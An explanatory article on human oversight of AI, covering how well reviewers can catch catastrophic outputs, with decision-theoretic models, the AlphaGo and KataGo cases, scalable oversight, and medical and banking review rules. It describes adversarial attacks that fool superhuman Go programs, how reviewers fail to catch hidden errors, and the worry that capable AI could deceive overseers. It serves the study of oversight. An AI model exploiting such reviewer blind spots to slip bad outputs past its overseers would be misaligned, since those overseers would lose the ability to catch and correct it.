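# Human ability to tell good AI outputs from catastrophic failures, and what its loss means for control

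## Why control is said to depend on telling good AI outputs from bad

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) often consists of one person looking at what a system has produced and deciding whether to use it, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or a programmer reads generated code. An *output* is whatever an AI system produces for use, whether a prediction, an answer, a program or an action. In *inspection*, a person called the *reviewer* examines an output before it takes effect and has the power to reject it. Inspection protects people only if the reviewer can tell a good output from a *catastrophic failure*, an output whose use causes severe or irreversible harm. AI safety researchers worry that reviewers will lose this ability as systems improve, and that human control will weaken as a result.

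Some of the clearest illustrations come from the board game Go, because the result eventually shows who won. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, and won four. Move 37 of the second game startled the experts. In its own account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had already beaten 5–0, said in a text published by Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, recalled that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo,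 a later Go program, would have played the same move after one exchange of stones.

In game four, Lee found a brilliant move 78, which Google also rated at 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo replied with a real error. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported that, according to a post by Hassabis, AlphaGo's value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position, still gave it around 70% at move 79. The estimate "dived" only at move 87. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned.

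So the program's own estimate was not a safe substitute for human judgement, though it had looked like one three days earlier. Hassabis told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's estimate pointed to victory from the midpoint of game two, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead, and that time the estimate was right. In game five AlphaGo made another early move that looked like a mistake. Hassabis (2016) left open in the official match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, whether it was one or "a creative and effective new move", and AlphaGo's win in that game did not show which it was.

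*Ground truth* is whether an output was right, however anyone establishes it. For these moves, it came from the rest of the game or from a later program's analysis, and nobody at the board had either.

### Strong programs that lose to a simple trick

Even a very strong program can make serious errors that someone needs to spot. Later Go programs are much stronger than AlphaGo's human opponents, yet they have a gross weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, or "adversary", solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate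 of its own chance of winning stayed above 99%, and it often collapsed just one move before the capture.

The adversary is a bad Go player. One member of the team, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the team's *Human games* page. Another member, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games, then used its trick without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server. People often describe this, correctly, as amateurs beating superhuman machines, but Pelrine is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts Pelrine at about amateur sixth dan, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess.

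How long the flaw lasted matters more for inspection. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw. It has also been hard to repair. KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to the program's training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained a new variant of the attack that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version ran 65,536 search steps per move. Two other defences also failed: repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a different network design. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed such exploits among the known imperfections of these programs.

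All of this needed an opponent looking for the flaw, which most AI users don't face, but a superhuman chess engine also fails in ordinary positions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, took 400,000 positions from a database of games and had the engine, Leela Chess Zero, rate each one before and after its own recommended move. The two ratings should be nearly equal, since a best move by definition keeps the position's value. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), they differed by more than 0.5 in about 0.03% of cases, or roughly 120 positions. In one, from a master-level game, the recommended move was a blunder that cut Black's estimated chance of winning from 68% to zero. Such failures are rare, and the engine's playing strength doesn't show where they will occur.

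### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reasoning from such cases to a loss of control runs as follows.

1. Some uses of AI are consequential: a single bad output can cause severe or irreversible harm.
2. Average test scores do not reveal which single outputs are the disastrous ones.
3. So someone must inspect outputs before they take effect.
4. Inspection works only if the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad.
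5. That ability falls as AI systems outgrow their reviewers.
6. So human control over the systems weakens.

Premise 1 is empirical and hardly anyone disputes it, though Go itself does not satisfy it, since a lost game harms nobody.

Premise 2 is partly a point of logic. A system that is right 99.9% of the time gets the same score whether its errors are trivial or disastrous. Whether strong systems make gross errors is an empirical question. The Go and chess results show that a system can be superhuman on average and still make blunders a novice would avoid, but they don't show how common this is elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

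Step 3 does not strictly follow from the first two premises. It also needs the assumption that only a person's inspection could stop the bad output, which is sometimes false. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot helicopter whose designers program it to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, whatever its learned controller proposes, so nobody has to judge the controller's outputs one by one. They add that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is much harder to achieve for a system that runs a power grid.

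Premise 4 is conceptual. If a reviewer rejects bad outputs no more often than good ones, the outputs that get through contain at least as large a share of bad ones as before, and the review has only wasted time. Rejecting every output would prevent all harm, but would leave nothing to use. How much more often a reviewer must reject bad outputs than good ones can be calculated, and depends heavily on how rare the bad ones are.

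The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 5, which is empirical and contested. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike defends it by arguing that AI can handle harder tasks as it progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. At some point, AI can handle tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate reliably. But Leike also gives the best reason to doubt the premise, which is that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. People can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and choose between phones they could never build. There are exceptions, including some in cryptography, but if the rule holds widely, a system could surpass its reviewers at producing outputs long before it surpassed them at checking.

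Chess shows the limit of that reply. Leike points out that nobody needs to understand a chess program's strategy to see whether it won. Fluri and colleagues agree about whole games, but say humans cannot determine the ground truth for single moves. Inspection, as the argument defines it, corresponds to judging a single move before it is played. People may still be able to judge results long after they can no longer judge proposals, but only judging the proposal helps when the harm cannot be undone.

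Reviewers can also improve. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, cites a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues that found human Go players got better after superhuman programs showed them new moves. Premise 5 claims a gap between people and AI systems, so it fails wherever people learn as fast as the systems do. In Go they did not keep up, and the players who learned from KataGo still missed the ring attack. How well people do in other fields has to be measured.

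Even if every premise holds, it follows only that control by inspection weakens. Other forms of control may or may not survive.

### From Wiener to scalable oversight

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He gave the example of a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but he warned that they might understand it only long after it had finished its task, so that their criticism would be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

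Wiener then distinguished the power to intervene from the information needed to use it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand, because they get no signal of where their limbs are. The operator of a fast machine has the same problem, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This is an early form of premise 4, and having an off switch does not solve the problem. Wiener's version of premise 5 differs from the modern one because it rests on speed, and Wiener thought it applied even to machines that did not surpass human intelligence in any way.

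Amodei and colleagues gave the problem its current name, *scalable oversight*, in a 2016 paper that described a fairly modest version of it. The designer knows what the system should do, or can find out by asking a person, but it is impractical to ask often. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but the robot can ask only occasionally. They also note that human checks on a learning system's risky actions run into the same problem, because the actions may be too numerous or too fast for anyone to judge.

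Within a few years, the meaning of "scalable oversight" had shifted from the effort of supervising AI to people's ability to do it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argued that with sufficiently intelligent systems the issue is safety rather than human effort, since people will be unable to tell whether a system is acting in their interest or deceiving them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as overseeing AI that may be better than its human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, and later work tends to cite this definition. The paper also used the term for the ability to give reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance.

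Labels and reward signals appear in that definition because people judge outputs during training as well as afterwards. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method for training language models, developers train a model to produce outputs that people approve, or that a second model predicts they would approve. Bowman and colleagues expect oversight techniques to build on RLHF but think it will need further development where models know important things that their supervisors do not. Leike expects RLHF to start failing at about the point where tasks become too hard for people to evaluate. If raters cannot tell good outputs from bad, their mistakes affect the model's training as well as later checks on its outputs.

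Both senses remain in use. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluation as two separate sources of the problem. More reviewers would help with the cost but not the difficulty. A system can be too difficult to evaluate even if it doesn't surpass the best experts, because it only has to exceed the abilities of the person reviewing it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the term to people who describe the software they want in plain language and receive a whole program that they cannot check.

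Tasks that need scalable oversight are by definition hard for people to evaluate, so *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the question of what an overseer should do when a system only appears to be misbehaving. A reviewer with a veto over AlphaGo's moves would have faced this question at move 37. Rejecting every move that looked wrong would have thrown away a winning idea. *Deference*, which means accepting an output because the system produced it, would have kept move 37 but also allowed the mistake at move 79.

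### Explaining an output and judging it

A reviewer may not understand how a system arrived at an output, or may not know whether the output is good. Discussions of oversight often conflate these two problems, and Wiener moved from one to the other within a paragraph. Premise 4 requires only that the reviewer can judge the output, and the Go cases show how much the ability to judge an output can differ from the ability to explain it.

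AlphaGo's programmers could explain how it chose move 37, but their explanation didn't establish whether the move was good. Michael Redmond, the professional who commented on the match in English, relayed their account to the American Go E-Journal. The part of the program that matches patterns had given the move odds of about one in ten thousand, which left it at the edge of the search. The search then worked through the variations and made it the first choice. A trace of move 79 would presumably have looked much the same, with a search and a favourable estimate leading to the chosen move. NPR reported that the programmers said they were not good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses. Redmond had the Go expertise they lacked and called the game as a whole exquisite, but he admitted that he did not really understand the mechanics.

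KataGo's failure under the ring attack is easier to recognise than to explain. Tseng and colleagues note that people can readily learn to defend against the attack, and a player who sees that the ring is about to be captured can recognise KataGo's play as a blunder without understanding neural networks. The explanation is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues traced the misjudgement to a few channels in one layer of the network. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause and suspect the practice of training a program only against itself.

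An explanation helps a reviewer most when ground truth will arrive too late, because the reasons for an output may then be the only thing left to examine. *AI Finds A Way* notes that game-playing models can now give their reasons in English. These reasons help only if the reviewer can check them more easily than the move itself and has grounds to believe that the move depended on them. If either condition fails, the reviewer has to judge the explanation as well as the move.

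## How accurate a human check must be to be worth having

Using a system can be worse than not using it at all, even if a human reviewer catches most of its bad outputs. That depends on how often the reviewer accepts bad outputs or rejects good ones, and on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Checking, releasing everything and blocking everything

The calculation uses six quantities:

- *p*, the *base rate*: the share of outputs that are bad before any check
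- *C*: the loss from releasing a bad output
- *B*: the benefit of releasing a good output
- *t*, the *catch rate*: the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects (the *miss rate* is 1 − *t*)
- *f*, the *false alarm rate*: the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects
- *k*: the cost of checking one output

The average value per output under each policy is then:

- Release everything: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*
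- Block everything: 0
- Check each output: (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *t*)*C* − *k*

With checking, people keep the benefit of the good outputs that the reviewer approves, lose *C* on each bad output that the reviewer approves, and lose *k* on every check. Setting the value of blocking at zero assumes that people who reject an output are no worse off than if the system did not exist.

Suppose the reviewer cannot tell good outputs from bad and so rejects both equally often. With *t* = *f*, the value of checking becomes (1 − *f*)[(1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*] − *k*, where the square bracket is the value of releasing everything. If that value is positive, checking yields only a fraction of it, minus *k*. If it is negative, checking yields at most zero, which blocking everything yields without a check. So checking never beats the better of the two blanket policies, releasing everything (deference)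 or blocking everything (refusal).

Medical statisticians judge diagnostic tests in the same way. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares a test with two defaults, intervening on every patient and intervening on none. In their hypothetical example, 10% of men with a raised blood marker have high-grade prostate cancer, and a test finds 40% of those cancers while wrongly flagging 10% of the other men. By their formula, a doctor willing to do 10 biopsies to find one cancer should use the test. A doctor who considers a missed cancer serious enough to justify 50 biopsies should skip the test and biopsy everyone, because it misses too many cancers.

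### A worked example

Suppose one output in a hundred is bad (*p* = 0.01), and the harm from a bad output is a thousand times the benefit from a good one (*C* = 1000, *B* = 1). The reviewer rejects a tenth of good outputs (*f* = 0.1), and checking uses no resources (*k* = 0). Releasing everything is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 per output. Checking is worth 0.891 − 10(1 − *t*) per output, where *t* is the share of bad outputs the reviewer catches.

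| Policy | Value per output | Chance that a released output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | −9.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Check, *t* = 0.5 | −4.11 | 1 in 179 |
| Check, *t* = 0.9 | −0.11 | 1 in 892 |
| Check, *t* = 0.911 | 0 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Check, *t* = 0.99 | +0.79 | 1 in 8,911 |

A reviewer who catches half the bad outputs prevents a great deal of harm compared with releasing everything. Switching the system off would still be better, even if the reviewer caught nine in ten.

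The last column shows why. An approved output is worth using only if its chance of being bad is below *B*/(*B* + *C*), here 1 in 1,001. Since 1 in 100 outputs is bad before review, the reviewer has to cut the rate among approved outputs about tenfold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same kind of threshold for treating patients, from the gain of treating someone who has the disease and the loss of treating someone who does not.

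The break-even catch rate is higher if you have to pay for the check. If checking costs half as much as a good output is worth, the rate rises from 0.911 to 0.961. If it costs more than 0.891 times what a good output is worth, even a reviewer who catches every bad output is not worth having.

The required accuracy also depends on how much harm a failure does. For *C* above 99, the break-even catch rate in this example is 1 − 89.1/*C*, which is 0.991 when *C* is 10,000 and 0.9991 when *C* is 100,000. If the harm is ten times greater, the reviewer can miss only a tenth as many bad outputs and still break even. At *C* = 99 the two blanket policies are worth the same, and any reviewer who rejects bad outputs more often than good ones does better than both.

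When *C* is below 99, releasing everything yields a net gain, and a reviewer's false alarms can make review worse than no review. To improve on releasing everything, a reviewer who rejects a tenth of good outputs must catch about 20% of bad ones when *C* is 50, and 99% when *C* is 10. The required catch rate also rises when failures are rarer. If *C* were 1000 but only one output in 10,000 were bad, the same reviewer would have to catch 99.99% of bad outputs. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would lower that requirement to 10%.

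### Why stricter instructions are not enough

Telling the reviewer to reject anything that looks at all doubtful raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, but doesn't make the reviewer better at telling good outputs from bad ones. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, explains why. The reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each output looks. Bad outputs look worse on average than good ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *threshold* is how wrong an output must look before the reviewer rejects it. Stricter instructions lower the threshold but leave sensitivity unchanged.

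Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who oversee AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the theory to score how well job candidates correct errors in AI-assisted work. It gives the standard formula *d′* = Φ⁻¹(*t*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*), where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

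The reviewer in the example who catches 50% of bad outputs with 10% false alarms has a *d′* of 1.28. If a manager orders this reviewer to catch 99%, the false alarm rate rises to about 85%. The check is then worth 0.05 per output, compared with 0.79 for a reviewer who catches 99% with 10% false alarms. No other threshold would make this reviewer's check worth much more than 0.05. The strict check slightly beats blocking everything, but only because it blocks nearly everything, and a small checking cost would cancel the gain.

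High stakes justify strict review. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. In the worked example, the reviewer should reject an output even when its appearance is up to ten times more typical of good outputs than of bad ones. The value of such a strict check depends on the reviewer's sensitivity, *d′*. At the best threshold, that value is 0.01 for a *d′* of 1, 0.28 for a *d′* of 2 and 0.64 for a *d′* of 3.

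A reviewer's threshold can also move for reasons unrelated to the outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's criteria. They varied the detail of the recommender's account of its own checking. The auditors rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations regardless of the account, but longer accounts raised the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations from 58% to 96%. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always visible, so the experiment doesn't show how these auditors handle hidden errors. It does show that a reviewer who rejects most outputs, good or bad, can seem discerning if only the errors they catch are counted.

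### Errors that look the same as good outputs

Some bad outputs may look exactly like good ones, although signal detection theory assumes at least a slight difference. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves, as a simple lemma, that anything a judge works out from what it perceives, including a verdict, must be the same for all inputs the judge cannot tell apart.

The proof is that a verdict is determined by what the judge perceives, so two inputs that produce the same perception produce the same verdict. A human reviewer may approve an output and later reject one that looks identical. Mahran treats such random variation as a further input to the judge. It cannot help the reviewer tell the two outputs apart, because it is unrelated to which one is bad.

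The lemma is nearly a tautology, but it matters for the decision model. Suppose a fifth of the bad outputs look to the reviewer exactly like ordinary good ones, and the reviewer catches all the other bad outputs without rejecting any good ones. In the worked example, the check is then worth 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per output. To catch the remaining bad outputs, the reviewer would also have to reject every good output that looks ordinary. Paying the reviewer more or warning them about the stakes helps only if it leads them to perceive something new.

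Mahran notes that the judge can be defined as a language model alone or as the model with its tools, and that changing the tools may change which inputs the whole system can tell apart. A human judge can also be defined with or without tools. A programmer may be unable to tell a correct program from a faulty one by reading the code, but will see the difference after running the right test.

Reviewers cannot find their own blind spots by introspection either. Mahran shows that if a judge cannot tell two cases apart when seeing them separately, the judge will report the same thing about both, so the reports cannot reveal that the cases differ. Seeing the cases side by side might reveal the difference. Otherwise, someone or something that can already tell them apart has to point it out.

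The lemma treats perception as all or nothing, but people often half-notice that something is wrong. Signal detection theory describes those intermediate cases better. Both imply that when an error leaves no trace in what the reviewer sees, the reviewer rejects it exactly as often as the good outputs it resembles.

### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer is not accurate enough, a second can check the same outputs, and the system's operators can release only what both approve. The second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same bad outputs. If each has a miss rate *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss a bad output with probability *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*). For *m* = 0.3, the pair catches 91% of bad outputs if their misses are independent (*r* = 0), but only 80.5% if *r* = 0.5.

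The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, independently of the other, together they reject 19%. In the worked example, a check by one reviewer who catches 70% of bad outputs is worth −2.11. Adding a second such reviewer raises the value to −0.10 if their misses are independent, but only to −1.15 if their misses are correlated at *r* = 0.5. A third reviewer whose errors are also independent would raise it to +0.45, making the check clearly worthwhile.

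Reviewers' misses can be correlated even when they never talk to each other, because some errors are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of the easier half of bad outputs and 55% of the harder half. Each then misses 30% overall, but about 15% of bad outputs get past both, compared with the 9% expected if their misses were independent. Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Eckhardt and Lee's *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* (1985) modelled these coincident errors probabilistically. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, their result shows that independently developed versions fail together more often than true independence would predict. The later paper adds that joint failures become less likely when the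 teams use different methods.

Breast cancer screening gives a rough estimate of how correlated human reviewers' misses are. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared eight radiologists reading alone with the same radiologists reading in pairs and settling disagreements by discussion. A single reader found 63.9% of cancers on average, and a pair found 68.6%. If the readers' misses had been independent and every suspicion had been acted on, a pair would have found about 87%. Under the formula above, the actual figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.8. That number combines several effects, since one reader can talk the other out of a correct suspicion, and some of the cancers were detected only between screening rounds and may not have been visible to any reader.

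*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms and shows more clearly how many unnecessary recalls a second reader adds. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. The second readers, who did not know the first readers' decisions, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. That is about 6.5 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about 3.8 for each cancer the first readers found. As with checks on AI outputs, whether the second reading is worthwhile depends on *C* and *B*.

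In Mahran's framework, an additional monitor adds to what a group can distinguish only if it separates at least one pair of cases that the existing members all confuse. Ten more reviewers with the same training may therefore achieve less than one who examines cases differently. The same concern applies to AI reviewers that share errors with the system they check.

### Why the numbers are hard to pin down

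The model's results depend on its inputs, which for catastrophic failures are mostly guesses. To estimate *p*, someone has to audit outputs and determine whether each is good or bad. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a standard statistical rule that an auditor needs about 3/*q* outputs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*. In the worked example, releasing everything becomes worthwhile only when fewer than 1 output in 1,001 is bad, so justifying that policy would take about 3,000 audits in a row without finding a bad output. If a failure were a thousand times worse, it would take about three million.

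*C* is even harder to estimate, because severe failures are rare and there are few past losses to average. The model also averages over many outputs, which is of little use if the first bad output does irreversible damage.

The most serious difficulty is that *t* changes with the other quantities. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. With those miss rates, a reviewer in the worked example who was tested on a batch in which half the outputs were bad would catch 93% of the bad ones and appear to clear the 91.1% bar. On the real stream, where 1% are bad, the same reviewer would catch 70%, and the check would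 be worth −2.01 even with no false alarms.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Some shift is reasonable, since a rarer target justifies more caution about raising an alarm, but it is harmful when a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm. The true effect may be smaller than the pooled estimate, because the larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reviewers at work rarely do.

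People also adjust how hard they look. In Lijo's model of checking, each extra minute of search adds less than the last, so a sensible reviewer searches less as the system improves. Until the system is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile, improving it makes the work faster but doesn't change the share of work that goes out with an error. A reviewer who overestimates the system lets more errors through. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checking financial briefs let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them when told that 3% of drafts contained an error, and in none when it knew the true rate of 30%.

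Human catch rates can change within a single session. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks in which a coding agent sometimes introduced an error that the automatic tests did not expose. The programmers fixed 28% of these errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. They caught 12 of 24 when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that vigilance after a failure fades quickly. Over longer periods, training a system can lower *t* by making its errors harder for people to see.

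Anyone measuring *t* therefore has to do so under working conditions. The usual method is to plant known errors among the outputs, but Lijo warns that this can overstate how many real errors a reviewer would catch. The planted errors also have to be as rare as real ones, or the reviewer will be more alert than usual. At a base rate of 1%, a thousand checked outputs contain about ten bad ones, which is too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 99%.

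## Human checks in medicine, banking and AI regulation

Institutions that rely on predictive software can check it at two points. Before release, experts examine the model or test it on past cases. Once the software is in use, a doctor or official may have to approve each output before anyone acts on it. US rules on medical software and the EU's AI Act both cover what a human checker should be able to see and understand, but neither requires the checker to catch a minimum share of errors.

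### Examining a model before release

In the mid-1990s, a large US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. The usual score for such models is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. On one dataset the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77, but the project still chose logistic regression.

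The reason was that another system, which expressed its rules in readable form, had learned from the data that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was very effective. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. The project's researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern.

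Accuracy scores could not reveal the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is right about the test patients. But if a hospital uses that prediction to decide whom to admit, it will send asthmatics home, where their risk is 20%. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* also notes that using the model for triage could change the treatment that made its predictions true. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) noted that a model scores better on the test set by learning such patterns. Caruana considered the model good for health insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen under normal care, but said it needed repair before being used for treatment decisions.

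The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural networks, but they were more worried about other dangerous patterns they could not see. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

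Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues showed that a readable model could also be accurate. Their model adds up separate risk scores for each feature of the patient and for a few pairs of features. Doctors can view each score as a graph and redraw or delete any that look wrong. On 14,199 patients from the old project, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspected the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network from the 1990s had probably also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the readable system that revealed the asthma rule had not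 learned those patterns.

Reading a model works only as well as the reader's knowledge allows. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse, and they might well have accepted a false rule that sounded plausible. Size also makes a model harder to check. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough to examine one by one. The team's model for predicting hospital readmissions had more than 4,000, and instead of examining them all, the team looked at its predictions for three patients and the six most important terms for each.

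The other way to check a model before release is to test it on cases from somewhere new. For example, Epic, a US maker of electronic health records, sold a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. In 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, they measured an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

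At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of those who did, and the model picked out 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays. In the terms used for reviewers, the model had a catch rate of 33% and a false alarm rate of about 17%, for a sensitivity (*d′*) of only about 0.5.

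The two methods find different faults. Testing the pneumonia model at another hospital would probably not have exposed the asthma rule, because that hospital would also have treated asthmatics aggressively. A doctor who read a sepsis model and found every term sensible would still not know how many cases it missed.

Banks have combined the two methods for years. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models for decisions such as lending. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people independent enough to object, skilled enough to find the faults and influential enough to get them fixed. These people assess whether a model's design makes sense and compare its forecasts with what later happens.

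The regulators revised the guidance in 2026 and left out generative and agentic AI because they considered such models "novel and rapidly evolving". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the passage and remarks that even the most mature discipline of risk management has excluded these systems. Generative and agentic systems would be harder to test in the traditional way. A credit model makes one kind of forecast, which can be checked once the borrower repays or defaults. An agent that writes reports and moves money produces many kinds of output, and for some of them no later event shows whether they were right.

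In autumn 2026, the US company Nolla Health launched an AI system in Utah that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that practising physicians, dermatologists and members of the state government reviewed the program's design before the launch. Nolla also reported that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases, but readers can learn little from that figure alone.

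The clinicians' agreement doesn't prove that the recommendations were correct, though. If they saw a recommendation before making up their own minds, they may sometimes have deferred to it. The 4% of cases where they disagreed could reflect preferences between two reasonable creams, or could include a dangerous mistake.

### Rules that rely on a clinician or overseer

Whether some medical software needs approval in the United States depends on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software, but a law passed in 2016 exempts certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals. The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January. Exempt software must meet four criteria:

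1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information such as patient records, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

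To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which inputs the software needs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and on what data. The software should also give the professional relevant details about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its users have enough time and training to assess the evidence. The tool still fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't adequately disclose which parts of the patient's record it considers or which variables most influenced its suggestions. It also gives too little detail about the data for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

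Software for urgent decisions also fails this test, however much it explains, because the professional probably won't have time to review its reasoning. So FDA treats a program that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. The agency cites *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it, and says, based on a single 2004 conference paper, that the bias grows when people must act urgently. The law firm Covington, in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), points out that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

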